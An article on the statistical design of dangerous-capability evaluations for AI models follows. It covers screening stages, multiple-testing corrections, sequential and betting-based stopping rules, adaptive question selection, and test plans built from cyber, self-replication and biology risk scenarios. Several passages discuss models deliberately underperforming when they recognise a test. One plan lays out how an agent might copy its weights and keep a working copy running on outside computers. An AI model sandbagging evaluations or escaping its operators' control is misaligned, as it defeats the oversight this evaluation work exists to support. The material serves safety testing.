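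A high overall sensitivity can hide this weakness. Suppose one in 20 dangerous models has only a narrow capability that the screen can't detect, so the screen flags these models 30% of the time, as often as it flags harmless ones. If it catches about 98% of the other dangerous models, its overall sensitivity is still 95%. If narrow models later become a quarter of all dangerous ones, the same screen's overall sensitivity falls to 81%.

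Developers may not notice the dangerous models that the screen misses, because in a staged programme only flagged models get the second test. In the table of 1,000 models, testers would discover many of the 240 false alarms but none of the ten dangerous models that the screen had cleared.

One reply is to set a low trigger, so that even a mildly worrying score leads to the next stage. The Forum reports that developers may err on the side of including too many models, since missing a capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Suppose a lower trigger raises the screen's sensitivity from 95% to 99% and cuts its specificity from 70% to 50%. Under the "both" rule, overall sensitivity rises from 85.5% to 89.1%, and the number of second tests rises from 430 to 598. Overall sensitivity can't exceed 90% however low the trigger is, because the second test misses a tenth of the dangerous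 models. The lower trigger also does little for narrow capabilities. If the screen can't distinguish models with these capabilities from harmless ones, it flags half of them and clears the rest.

The other reply is to give the full assessment to a random sample of the cleared models. Sampling a tenth of the 570 cleared models would add 57 tests and give testers about a 61% chance of catching at least one of the ten dangerous models, though they would probably miss most of them. They would also wrongly flag about six harmless models, so each positive result would need further investigation.

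Random checks are much better at revealing that the screen is faulty. If the screen had missed 80 dangerous models instead of ten, checking the same proportion of models would flag about 13 instead of six or seven, and would almost certainly catch some of the dangerous ones. But this requires many models. A developer that clears eight models a year and checks each with a probability of 10% has a 43% chance of checking none. It would do better to examine every major release in depth and use random checks for the more numerous minor updates and small models.

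A more direct solution than either reply is to put a cheap test of the narrow capability in the first stage. OpenAI's automated biology tests do this by measuring laboratory troubleshooting rather than general intelligence. This works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. For others, the Forum advises experts to consider what is new about a model, such as a new type of input that could help with laboratory work, and to assess the model thoroughly even if its general scores are below the frontier. Unexpectedly low scores may also warrant a thorough assessment, because they can mean that the test is broken or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

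## Error rates and stopping rules when many parameters are tested

Every test can give a wrong result, so a suite with more tests is more likely to produce at least one error. Suppose a suite tests ten capabilities that are all below their thresholds, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning it wrongly indicates that the threshold has been reached. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

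### Correcting for false alarms

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has to use a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most ten times 0.5%, or 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and sometimes flags more capabilities. It uses p-values, each of which is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the capability were below its threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents whose results vary from run to run, sets out the steps. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 5%/10, the second with 5%/9, the third with 5%/8, and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its cutoff.

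Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.2%, 0.54% and 2%. Bonferroni flags only the first, because the others are above 0.5%. Holm also flags the second, which is below 5%/9 (0.56%), but not the third, which is above 5%/8 (0.63%).

Both corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of danger, which also makes a real danger easier to miss. Suppose each test has 90% power without a correction, meaning it would flag a dangerous capability 90% of the time. If testers apply the Bonferroni standard to the same number of runs, power falls to about 64%, and the test misses more than a third of dangerous capabilities instead of a tenth. Restoring 90% power would take about 74% more runs.

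Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a result is flagged. If a flag only triggers a second, better test, a false alarm does little harm, so testers might leave the first round uncorrected and correct only the results used to make the decision.

Failing to flag a capability is also different from ruling it out, so *AgentAssay* uses three verdicts. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". With 180 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the whole interval lies above 85%, so the agent passes.

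### Ruling out every capability

To rule out a capability, testers start by assuming it has reached its threshold and look for strong evidence that it hasn't. The error they then need to control is clearing a dangerous capability.

If any one of ten capabilities is enough to cause harm, testers have to rule out all ten before clearing the model. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, with no correction for running ten tests. The testers can wrongly clear the model only if at least one capability has reached its threshold and the test for that capability wrongly rules it out. That test makes this error at most 5% of the time, and requiring the model to pass the other nine tests as well cannot raise the rate. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies the principle to AI evaluation and credits it to a 1982 paper by Berger.

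A safe model will often fail when it must pass every test. If each test has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of clearing a capability that is truly below its threshold, and the results are independent, the chance of clearing all ten capabilities is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Clearing a safe model 90% of the time requires about 99% power per test, which takes roughly 80% more runs per capability.

Whether testers need a correction therefore depends on both the claim and the way the capabilities combine in the risk scenario:

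| What the harm requires | Claim | What the tests have to show | Correction needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one capability | The model is dangerous | At least one has reached its threshold | Yes |
| Any one capability | The model is safe | All are below their thresholds | No |
| All capabilities together | The model is dangerous | All have reached their thresholds | No |
| All capabilities together | The model is safe | At least one is below its threshold | Yes |

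In the last row, an attack needs all ten capabilities, so one missing capability blocks it, and testers may search the results for one that seems to be missing. If all ten have reached their thresholds, a search without a correction for multiple tests still has a 40% chance of finding one. Testers don't need the correction if they name the capability they expect to be missing before they see any results.

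A different approach works when the capabilities add up, as when a model saves an attacker labour on several kinds of work. The decision then depends on a single weighted average. Hait shows that testers can draw tasks at random in proportion to the weights and treat all the results as one stream, with one error rate. In a simplified case with ten equally weighted capabilities and a fixed total number of runs, guaranteeing each capability separately makes the intervals at least √10 (about 3.2) times as wide as the interval for the average. But an average is no help if one capability is enough for harm, because weak results on the other nine can hide a strong one.

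### What an unbroken run of failures can exclude

Testers often want to rule out a capability because the model never succeeded. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't exclude at the 5% level is the one for which this chance is exactly 5%:

highest remaining rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, the answer is 26%. A useful approximation for larger numbers is 3/n.

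| Runs without a success | Highest rate not excluded | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds on this bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983, to work out which safety claims a clean result can support. Excluding a 1% rate takes 299 trials, which is feasible for short prompts but expensive for long agent runs. Showing an improvement takes more trials, since 458 are needed for a clean result to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten. For rarer events, a clean result gives little evidence of an improvement. After 520 trials without a harmful output, a rate of 0.05% is only about 1.3 times as well supported as 0.1%.

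For rare harms, testers gain more from a procedure that separates dangerous models from safe ones than from a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing procedure succeeds 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to give equally strong evidence that a harm occurs at a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the procedure instead succeeds 90% of the time with dangerous models and 85% with safe ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5.

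All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent, and they apply only to the tasks tested. If a model deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test, even a thousand failures provide almost no evidence that it lacks the capability.

Requiring no successes is also a poor rule when a model must pass on all ten capabilities in a suite. Suppose testers want to exclude a success rate of 26% on each capability at the 5% level, and the model's true rate on each is a harmless 5%. With ten runs per capability, the model passes only if it fails all 100 runs, which happens less than 1% of the time. With 40 runs per capability, testers can allow up to five successes on each, and the model has an 87% chance of passing on all ten.

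### Why checking repeatedly inflates errors

Repeating a test when a capability doesn't clear raises the chance of clearing it by mistake. If the capability has reached its threshold and each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, two independent attempts have a 9.75% chance of doing so at least once.

The same problem arises if testers check the results as they come in and stop when they look good. Each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result, and stopping there prevents later data from correcting it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies comparing two groups that did not really differ. When the results were checked up to 100 times and the study stopped if the p-value fell below 5%, 37.6% of studies produced a false positive. Even five evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

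Deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far can bias a capability estimate down or up. A developer who hopes to release a model may stop after it fails several tasks in a row, and a tester who hopes to report a dangerous capability may stop after several successes.

One solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use Pocock's method from clinical trials, which applies the same significance level at every check. With five evenly spaced checks, that level has to be about 1.6% to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Testers can run the tasks in parallel batches and check after each batch.

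### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets testers check the results after every run. Testers first choose two success rates, one they would accept and one they want to detect, and an acceptable rate for each kind of error. For example, they might treat a 20% success rate as harmless and a 60% rate as dangerous, and set both error rates at 5%.

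The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each run, testers multiply the score by how much likelier the result is at the dangerous rate than at the harmless one:

- after a success, by 0.6/0.2, or 3
- after a failure, by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5

They stop when the score crosses one of two limits:

upper limit = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate = 0.95/0.05 = 19

lower limit = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053

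At the upper limit they flag the capability, and at the lower limit they rule out the dangerous rate. Between the limits, they keep going. Here is one short series of runs:

| Run | Result | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.5 | Continue |
| 2 | Success | 1.5 | Continue |
| 3 | Failure | 0.75 | Continue |
| 4 | Failure | 0.375 | Continue |
| 5 | Failure | 0.188 | Continue |
| 6 | Failure | 0.094 | Continue |
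| 7 | Failure | 0.047 | Stop and clear |

Five failures in a row would have cleared the capability, so the early success delayed the verdict by two runs. Three successes in a row would have flagged it.

A test with a fixed number of runs would need 17 to keep both errors below 5%. Wald's test takes about nine runs on average if the true rate is 20%, and about eight if it is 60%. *AgentAssay* cites a theorem that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is 20% or 60%. Testing a model with a true rate of 40% would usually take longer, and the 5% limits on errors don't apply there because neither verdict is clearly wrong.

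Wald's test is well suited to ruling out ten capabilities. If any one of them is enough for harm, the chance of wrongly clearing a capability can stay at 5%, but the chance of wrongly flagging one must fall to 0.5%. This raises the test's upper limit from 19 to 190 and barely changes the lower one. Testers would now need five successes in a row to flag a capability, but still five failures in a row to clear it. The average number of runs rises by only about one for a harmless capability, but by about six for a dangerous one.

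Each sequential test continues until it reaches a verdict, so a harmless capability is eventually cleared unless it is wrongly flagged. If the true rate is 20% on all ten capabilities, the chance of clearing them all is about 0.995¹⁰, or 95%, compared with 35% for ten fixed tests with 90% power. Testers need to budget for an occasional long series of runs when the evidence is unclear. If they stop at a maximum number of runs, they should report any capability without a verdict as inconclusive.

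### Evidence as a running bet

Wald's score can also be read as the money held by a bettor who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is 20%. Each success triples the money and each failure halves it. If the hypothesis is true, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. A bettor who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the money reaches $20, testers can reject the hypothesis with an error rate of at most 5%, however often they checked the results.

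The bettor's money is an e-value. Testers can also bet against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, which in this example means it has a 60% success rate. The bet used here is fair at that rate. It doubles the money after a failure and cuts it to a third after a success. After the seven runs in the table, the bettor has $21.33, enough to reject the dangerous rate.

Unlike Wald's test, this method doesn't require testers to continue until they reach a limit. They can stop because the money ran out or the release date arrived, and report the bettor's winnings so far. They can also change the size of the bets as they learn, provided they set each bet before they see its result. Because of this flexibility, the method tends to give fewer false positives than permitted, so it usually needs more data to detect a real effect. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 checks, the e-value procedure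 gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, below the permitted 5%.

Betting also lets testers decide what to test next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor looking for a failure mode, meaning any sufficiently large group of inputs on which a system performs below a target. The auditor can choose each group based on the results so far and bet that the system will do badly on it. If no failure mode exists, none of these bets has a positive expected return, so the auditor can place them all from a single pot of money. The procedures sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

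The same idea would help in testing for ten dangerous capabilities. Testers could keep one pot and bet on whichever capability looked most worrying. If the pot reached $20, they could conclude at the 5% level, without a Bonferroni correction, that at least one capability had reached its threshold, but they would be less sure which one.

A betting pot that never grows is weaker evidence than one that does, because the testers may have bet on the wrong capabilities. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing an audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that existed, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. They warn against broad claims of robustness when the auditor is weak.

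Testers who want an estimate instead of a verdict can run a separate bet against each possible success rate. The rates that the bets have not yet rejected form a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid no matter when testers stop. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if testers choose the number of questions in advance, according to *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026).

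### How much early stopping saves

Arviv and colleagues measured the savings from stopping early, using recorded results from 206 vision-language models, which take both images and text. Narrowing the 95% interval for a model's overall score to ±2.5 points took 20% of the questions, ±2 points took about 30%, and ±1.5 points took about half.

Their procedure with a threshold is closer to a safety decision. They dropped models that were clearly below 60 points and stopped testing the others once their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full question budget, compared with 50% without the threshold.

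Sequential testing saved the fewest questions when two models were close. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, those more than 2 points apart usually needed less than 40% of the questions, while those less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions could reliably separate only 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method separated 76%. These results were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so a team that needed all its verdicts to be right at once would save fewer questions.

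This pattern limits the benefit of early stopping in tests for dangerous capabilities. Early stopping saves the fewest runs when a model is close to the threshold, as a new frontier model may be. A weak model will be far below it, so a few runs will be enough to reach a conclusion.

Sequential testing can also take longer, as Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation. At the median time and cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range, nine runs in sequence would take about six days, while a fixed test could start all 17 runs at once. Stopping early would save only about $1,300. For ranges, checking the results after each batch of parallel runs is probably a better compromise than checking after every run.

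*EarlyEval* (2026) saves time within each run by stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting whether it would have succeeded. This could be risky when ruling out a dangerous capability, since some models were still making progress on AISI's ranges at the token limit.

### Choosing questions that measure several abilities

Stopping rules determine how many questions a model gets. Adaptive testing also uses the model's earlier answers to choose which questions to ask. It relies on item response theory to estimate the model's ability and each question's difficulty.

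When a test measures one ability, the most informative question is usually one that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, because testers learn little from a result they could have predicted. When a test measures several abilities, the best question also depends on what testers already know about each one, so a question about a well-measured ability adds little even if the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

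In the earlier example on finding faults, the first task requires only the ability to trace code, while the second depends equally on tracing and on knowledge of a software library. Suppose testers begin equally unsure about the two abilities, and the model always has a 50% chance of succeeding at the next task. If testers plot their uncertainty as an ellipse, with one ability on each axis, the best next task is the one that shrinks the ellipse's area most.

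At first, a tracing task would shrink the ellipse's area by about 11% and a mixed task by 6%, so the testers choose tracing. Each tracing task narrows the ellipse in one direction but doesn't shorten it in the other. After eight tracing tasks, the two kinds of task are equally useful. After a ninth, the mixed task is better because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns library knowledge.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used a rule of this kind to test an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The researchers had records of 574 runs over 52 days, made while developers kept changing the agent. They used the first 287 to estimate each question's difficulty, then tried to predict the full scores in the other 287 from only some of the answers.

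| Method | Average error, 100 questions | Average error, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Fixed set covering all difficulties | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
| Random questions | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |

Adapting the choice of questions to a single ability was barely more accurate than choosing at random with 100 questions, and less accurate with 20, where the error was 9.79 points compared with 7.22. Most of the benefit at 100 questions came from measuring several abilities.

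The study by She and Lin has a serious limitation for safety testing. They measured the error in the overall score, which they acknowledge doesn't directly test decisions at a threshold. An average error of 2 points is harmless if the agent is 20 points below the threshold, but could easily reverse the verdict if the agent is 1 point below. Their agent also changed gradually, so its past results were a good guide to its next ones, whereas a new frontier model may be less like its predecessors.

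In their April 2026 work, Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on unseen tasks, which was a harder problem because it involved many different models and tasks. Their rule picks the item that most reduces uncertainty about the scores they want to predict, rather than about the abilities themselves, so it tends to favour abilities that matter for many tasks. The gains soon diminish. The average error was just under 7 percentage points with 16 items, and getting it under 6 took 128.

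Items also vary greatly in how many tokens they use. For one model, a question from a set about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. When the researchers chose items by expected information per expected token, the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens did not work well.

Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random could narrow a confidence sequence faster than choosing them by more adaptive rules. Adaptive rules depend on predictions about the new model, which may be wrong. They may also give some questions a very small chance of selection, which forces the bets to be small.

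Adaptive methods could also miss dangerous capabilities. When they have few answers from a model, Krumdick and colleagues start from the typical abilities of earlier models and the usual relationships between those abilities. If models that are good at general science have usually been good at biology, the method will predict a new model's biology score largely from its science answers. This works for ordinary models but could badly underestimate one trained mainly on biological data. Testers can therefore use adaptive methods to decide which capabilities need a closer look, but not to rule out a dangerous one.

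### Comparing models that took different tests

Irregular says that adapting a suite to how well a model does can yield more information, but warns that it may make the suite inconsistent or unreliable. If model A answers half of a set of hard questions and model B answers half of a set of easy ones, both score 50%, although A is probably better. Ling and colleagues similarly object that when models take different paths through a test, their results are harder to compare directly and to reproduce.

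Evaluators can compare estimated abilities, or estimated scores on the full benchmark, instead of raw scores. In She and Lin's data, adaptive testing that estimated several abilities ranked the runs almost exactly as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.992 at 300 questions. *EarlyEval* reports that another adaptive method, Fluid Language Model Benchmarking, reduces the variance of results and keeps tests from becoming so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Adaptive scores may therefore compare models more precisely than raw scores on the same number of random questions.

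This reply assumes that the questions' relative difficulty is about the same for the new model as for the older ones. If a model has memorised some of the answers, or is strong in an unusual area, the adjustment will be wrong. Ling and colleagues recommend correcting for uneven selection and keeping complete logs, which lets other testers check the calculation. But testers can't tell from the logs how model A would have answered the questions that only model B received.

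She and Lin gave the agent's developers fixed sets of 100 to 400 questions rather than deploy their most accurate method. Fixed sets can run in parallel and show exactly which answers have changed since the last version. A compromise would be to give every model the same core set and choose the remaining questions adaptively. The core answers would allow direct comparison and a check on whether the old difficulty estimates still fit.

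The objection matters more for relative assessments, which need the same questions for the new model and the older one, or a reliable way to adjust for different questions. A decision based on a fixed capability threshold doesn't require comparing models, so testers can give each model different questions and stop at different times, provided they apply the same threshold and error limits to every model.

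## Deriving a test plan from a risk scenario

The paper by Gekker and colleagues works through an example about software developers at critical infrastructure. The example ends with a threshold, and it has enough detail for testers to continue from there to a full plan.

### Software developers inside critical infrastructure

In the example, a decision maker has to determine whether an AI system may be deployed. The worry is that the system would enable software developers with no security training to attack their employer's infrastructure. The decision maker is concerned only with attacks by employees in its own jurisdiction over the coming year. Experts will interpret the test results.

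These assumptions make much of the testing unnecessary. The developers can already program, have some knowledge of the site and work inside its network, so programming, basic knowledge of the infrastructure and research on the target from outside are not critical capabilities. The developers lack the ability to move from one machine to another while keeping malicious code running. Malicious code probably does no damage if basic security software would stop it, so the paper suggests testing against security products that meet the local standard and that sites use now or will use next year. Code reaches the threshold if it spreads through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

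In the plan below, "Added" marks choices that go beyond the paper.

| Choice | Insider plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to allow deployment, with experts interpreting the results | Gekker and colleagues |
| Measured parameters | Moving between machines; hiding (keeping code running despite security software) | Capability from the paper, split added |
| Combination rule | The attack needs both | Implied by the paper |
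| Threshold | 10% for the whole attack; 40% for either part alone | 10% from the paper, 40% added |
| Task structure | 80 chained runs, and 60 separate runs for each part | Added |
| Session | Fresh for every run | Added |
| Schedule | Concurrent | Added |
| Stopping rule | None; the number of runs is fixed | Added |
| Result that clears the system | At most 3 successes in the chain and 17 in each part | Added |

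A run is one attempt from a clean start. In a chained run, the system gets what a developer on staff would have, including an ordinary account and a map of the network. Its code has to reach another machine and leave a harmless marker there instead of causing damage.

Testing only the full chain isn't enough, because the developer may be able to do part of the work. Suppose a developer working alone manages each of the two parts 25% of the time, and so completes the attack about 6% of the time. If the system does one part 40% of the time and the developer does the other, they succeed 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%, of the time. A system that moves between machines 50% of the time but hides its code only 4% of the time would complete 2% of chains by itself, but it would raise this developer's success rate to 12.5%, which is above the threshold. Testing each part separately can detect this. The 25% is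 an assumption, and in practice testers would measure it or ask security experts for an estimate.

Ruling out a 10% success rate takes only 29 runs if none succeeds. But a system with a harmless true rate of 2% would fail that test 44% of the time. With 80 runs, testers can allow up to three successes and still keep the chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 10% rate below 5%, while a system with a 2% rate passes 92% of the time. Between four and 13 successes would be inconclusive, and 14 or more would be good evidence that the rate is above 10%. Finishing all 80 runs is worthwhile because it helps the experts who interpret the results distinguish an inconclusive result from a clearly dangerous one. The three tests need no correction for multiple testing, since the system must pass all of them.

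The decision covers every kind of critical infrastructure in the jurisdiction, so each chained run should use a different small network. Repeated runs on a few networks would give less independent evidence.

### An agent that works without supervision

Suppose an AI company wants to leave an agent running for a month on the company's computing cluster. The risk is that the agent will set up a working copy of itself on outside computers and keep it there, without human help. Gekker and colleagues recommend scoring completion of the whole task for autonomous systems. The four capabilities come from AISI's RepliBench.

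| Choice | Agent plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may run unsupervised, by an automatic rule | Added |
| Measured parameters | Obtaining the model's weights; starting a copy elsewhere; obtaining money or computing power; keeping access | RepliBench |
| Combination rule | Replication needs all four | RepliBench |
| Threshold | 2% for the whole chain | Added |
| Task structure | 149 chained runs, then 51 separate runs | Emphasis on the whole task from Gekker and colleagues, numbers added |
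| Session | Shared within a chained run, including stored memory; clean start for the next run | Added |
| Schedule | Staged, with the chain first | Added |
| Stopping rule | End the chained runs at the first success | Added |
| Result that changes the decision | One confirmed success keeps the agent under supervision | Added |

If 149 runs produce no successes, testers can exclude a success rate of 2% or higher at the 5% significance level. Allowing even one success would take 236 runs, which is more than the budget. The zero-success rule can raise false alarms, since an agent with a true success rate of 0.5% would succeed at least once in 149 runs about 53% of the time. Here a false alarm only means that somebody has to keep watching the agent.

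The 2% threshold is harder to defend. An agent that fails can try again, and at 2% per attempt it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts. The threshold therefore makes sense only if the company's monitoring would usually catch a failed attempt. If it wouldn't, the company might need to exclude 1%, which takes 299 runs. The right response would then be to ask for more runs rather than keep the 2% threshold to stay within budget.

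Stopping at the first success doesn't raise the chance of wrongly clearing the agent, because no later result could clear it after one success. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would first succeed after about 20 runs on average. After stopping, testers could spend the remaining runs on separate tests to find out which safeguards would help most.

The agent will work in one known place, so testers should build one faithful copy of the company's cluster instead of many different networks. If the agent gets out through a configuration mistake in the copy, its success may be weak evidence of skill, but the real cluster could contain the same mistake, so testers should check for it there before they discard the run.

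If the chain produces no success, the remaining 51 runs test the three later steps, with 17 runs per step, each starting from a correct result for the previous step. These runs can't show that the agent is safe, since 17 failures in a row rule out only a success rate above 16%. But if the agent often succeeds at all three steps, the protection of the weights is the only barrier left, and the company should strengthen it before the next version arrives.

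This plan assumes that the agent tries to pass the test. An agent that wanted to escape would have a reason to fail on purpose, so this plan depends more than the insider plan does on good elicitation and on checks for deliberate underperformance.

### Why the two plans divide 200 runs differently

| | Insider plan | Agent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chained runs | 80 | 149 |
| Separate runs | 120 | 51 |
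| Success rate to exclude for the whole chain | 10% | 2% |
| Who can supply a missing step | The developer | Nobody |

Swapping how the two plans divide their runs would make both worse. With only 80 chained runs, the agent test could not rule out any success rate below 3.7%, even if every run failed. The insider plan would less often pass a system that is safe under its assumptions, such as one that succeeds at each part 20% of the time and at the whole chain 4% of the time. That system passes all three tests about 55% of the time with 80 chained runs and 60 for each part, but only about 33% of the time with 149 chained runs and 25 for each part, because the smaller separate tests are too imprecise to clear it as often.

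Part of the difference comes from the threshold. If the company chose to exclude 10% for the agent, 80 chained runs would be enough for that plan too. The other 120 runs would still matter less to the decision than in the insider plan, because there is no person to turn success at one step into a completed attack.

Tests with the same number of runs can differ in cost. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range, 149 chained runs would cost about $25,000. Testing code that only has to cross a small network would probably cost much less.

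### Changing the insider's skill

The paper's choice of a software developer strongly affects the insider plan. The next table keeps the 10% threshold and 200 runs, changing only what the employee can do alone. All the success rates are assumptions.

| Employee | Success alone at moving | Success alone at hiding | Chained runs | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker who can't program | 0% | 0% | 200 | None |
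| Software developer | 25% | 25% | 80 | 60 for each part |
| Security engineer | 80% | 10% | None | 200, all on hiding |

The office worker can't supply either part, so only the whole chain matters, as it does for the agent. The test also has to be harder, because the system no longer has someone to repair its code or explain the network, and the testers shouldn't fill that role.

The security engineer completes the attack 8% of the time alone, and hiding is almost the only thing that limits this rate. No amount of help with moving could raise it above 10%. If testers can rule out a 10% success rate at hiding, they have also ruled it out for any attack in which the system does the hiding, provided that hiding is no easier when the system has done the earlier work itself. Testers can rule out that rate with 200 runs if the system succeeds in no more than 12.

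The decision, the fresh sessions and the concurrent schedule are the same for all three employees, but the measured parameters, the task structure and the thresholds for the parts differ. If a plan specifies only an "insider", it leaves out which employee is meant, and that can change which kind of test every run is.

### A novice with a laboratory task

In another scenario, a person with no laboratory experience asks a chatbot for advice while attempting a biological procedure. The company has to decide whether the chatbot needs biology safeguards before its public release. Testers would use a harmless procedure that requires similar skills.

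| Choice | Novice plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to require biology safeguards | Added |
| Measured parameters | The chatbot's troubleshooting advice; the rise in novices' completion rate | Added |
| Combination rule | The procedure needs every step, but the novice or the chatbot may supply the knowledge for each | Added |
| Threshold | A rise of 15 percentage points | Added |
| Task structure | Separate questions for the chatbot, then a chained task for people | Attention to parts from Gekker and colleagues, rest added |
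| Session | Participants keep one conversation throughout | Added |
| Schedule | Staged, with the questions first | Frontier Model Forum |
| Stopping rule | End after the questions if the chatbot is clearly weak; otherwise test 100 people | Added |
| Result that changes the decision | Safeguards stay unless the trial rules out a 15-point rise | Added |

The plan specifies a number of people instead of a number of runs. Each person takes part only once, because someone who has completed the procedure with the chatbot remembers how to do it. Testers randomly assign half of the participants to use the chatbot and half to use ordinary internet search.

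Gekker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk that a suite can measure. Absolute risk is the direct risk from the system. Marginal risk is the increase over what other technology and available information already make possible. Residual risk is the increase that remains if nobody bypasses the safeguards. The trial measures marginal risk, since it compares the chatbot with a search engine. Participants should have a version that doesn't refuse biology questions, because with refusals switched on, the trial would measure residual risk. A reassuring result might then only mean that the safeguards work, which wouldn't justify leaving them out.

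Few participants may reach the last steps, as in RAND's cyber trial. Testers can set a deadline for each step and give anyone who misses it the correct result so they can continue. That participant still counts as failing the whole procedure, but testers get data on the later steps. Some steps may need a trained person to prepare the material, which adds to the expense.

A trial of 100 people is small for this purpose. If 10% of novices complete the procedure with or without the chatbot, testers with 50 people in each group have about an 80% chance of ruling out a 15-point rise. If the chatbot raises completion by 5 points, that chance falls to about 45%. So an inconclusive result is likely even for a chatbot that helps only a little, and under this plan the safeguards would then stay. Checking the results early would save little, because testers would probably run many participants at the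 same time.

Guidance on such studies is still at an early stage. NAAIMES leaves them out of its guide. NIST announced the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups for its safety and security chapter, which covers models with "systemic risk". In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

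Companies that sign the code agree to develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, in appropriate number and detail, and to build on those scenarios when they model the risk. Their evaluations must suit both the model and the risk, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. An appendix requires the evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

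The scenario shapes the test most clearly through elicitation, because testers have to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the scenario's misuse actors could. In the insider plan, testers must give the system at least the tools and access that an employed developer would have. The security engineer's version also needs stronger elicitation than the office worker's, a difference that the division of runs doesn't reflect.

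The code calls for some staging. Signatories run lighter tests, which may be automated, at set points in a model's life, and broaden or deepen the assessment depending on the results. They carry out a full assessment at least before release. Within each risk analysis, however, gathering information, testing, modelling and estimating may overlap and repeat. The measures on risk modelling and evaluation and the appendix on evaluations do not specify the order of individual tests or whether to chain them or run them separately.

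The code says testers should have time to design, run and analyse their evaluations, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most cases. The agent plan's 149 chained runs would take about 96 days one after another if each lasted as long as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range. In batches of ten, they would take about ten days, or somewhat longer because each batch has to wait for its slowest run. The code also asks companies to pay for enough computing power for long runs, parallel execution and repeats.

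The text dates from July 2025. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

American guidance is less settled. NIST announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST appears not to have issued a final version since, and NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July. The draft has evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks that meet them, then run the tests, then analyse and report the results. NIST's outline gives this order for the evaluator's work but does not mention the order of the tests themselves. The document covers only automated benchmarks, so it would apply to the chatbot questions in the novice plan but not to the trial.

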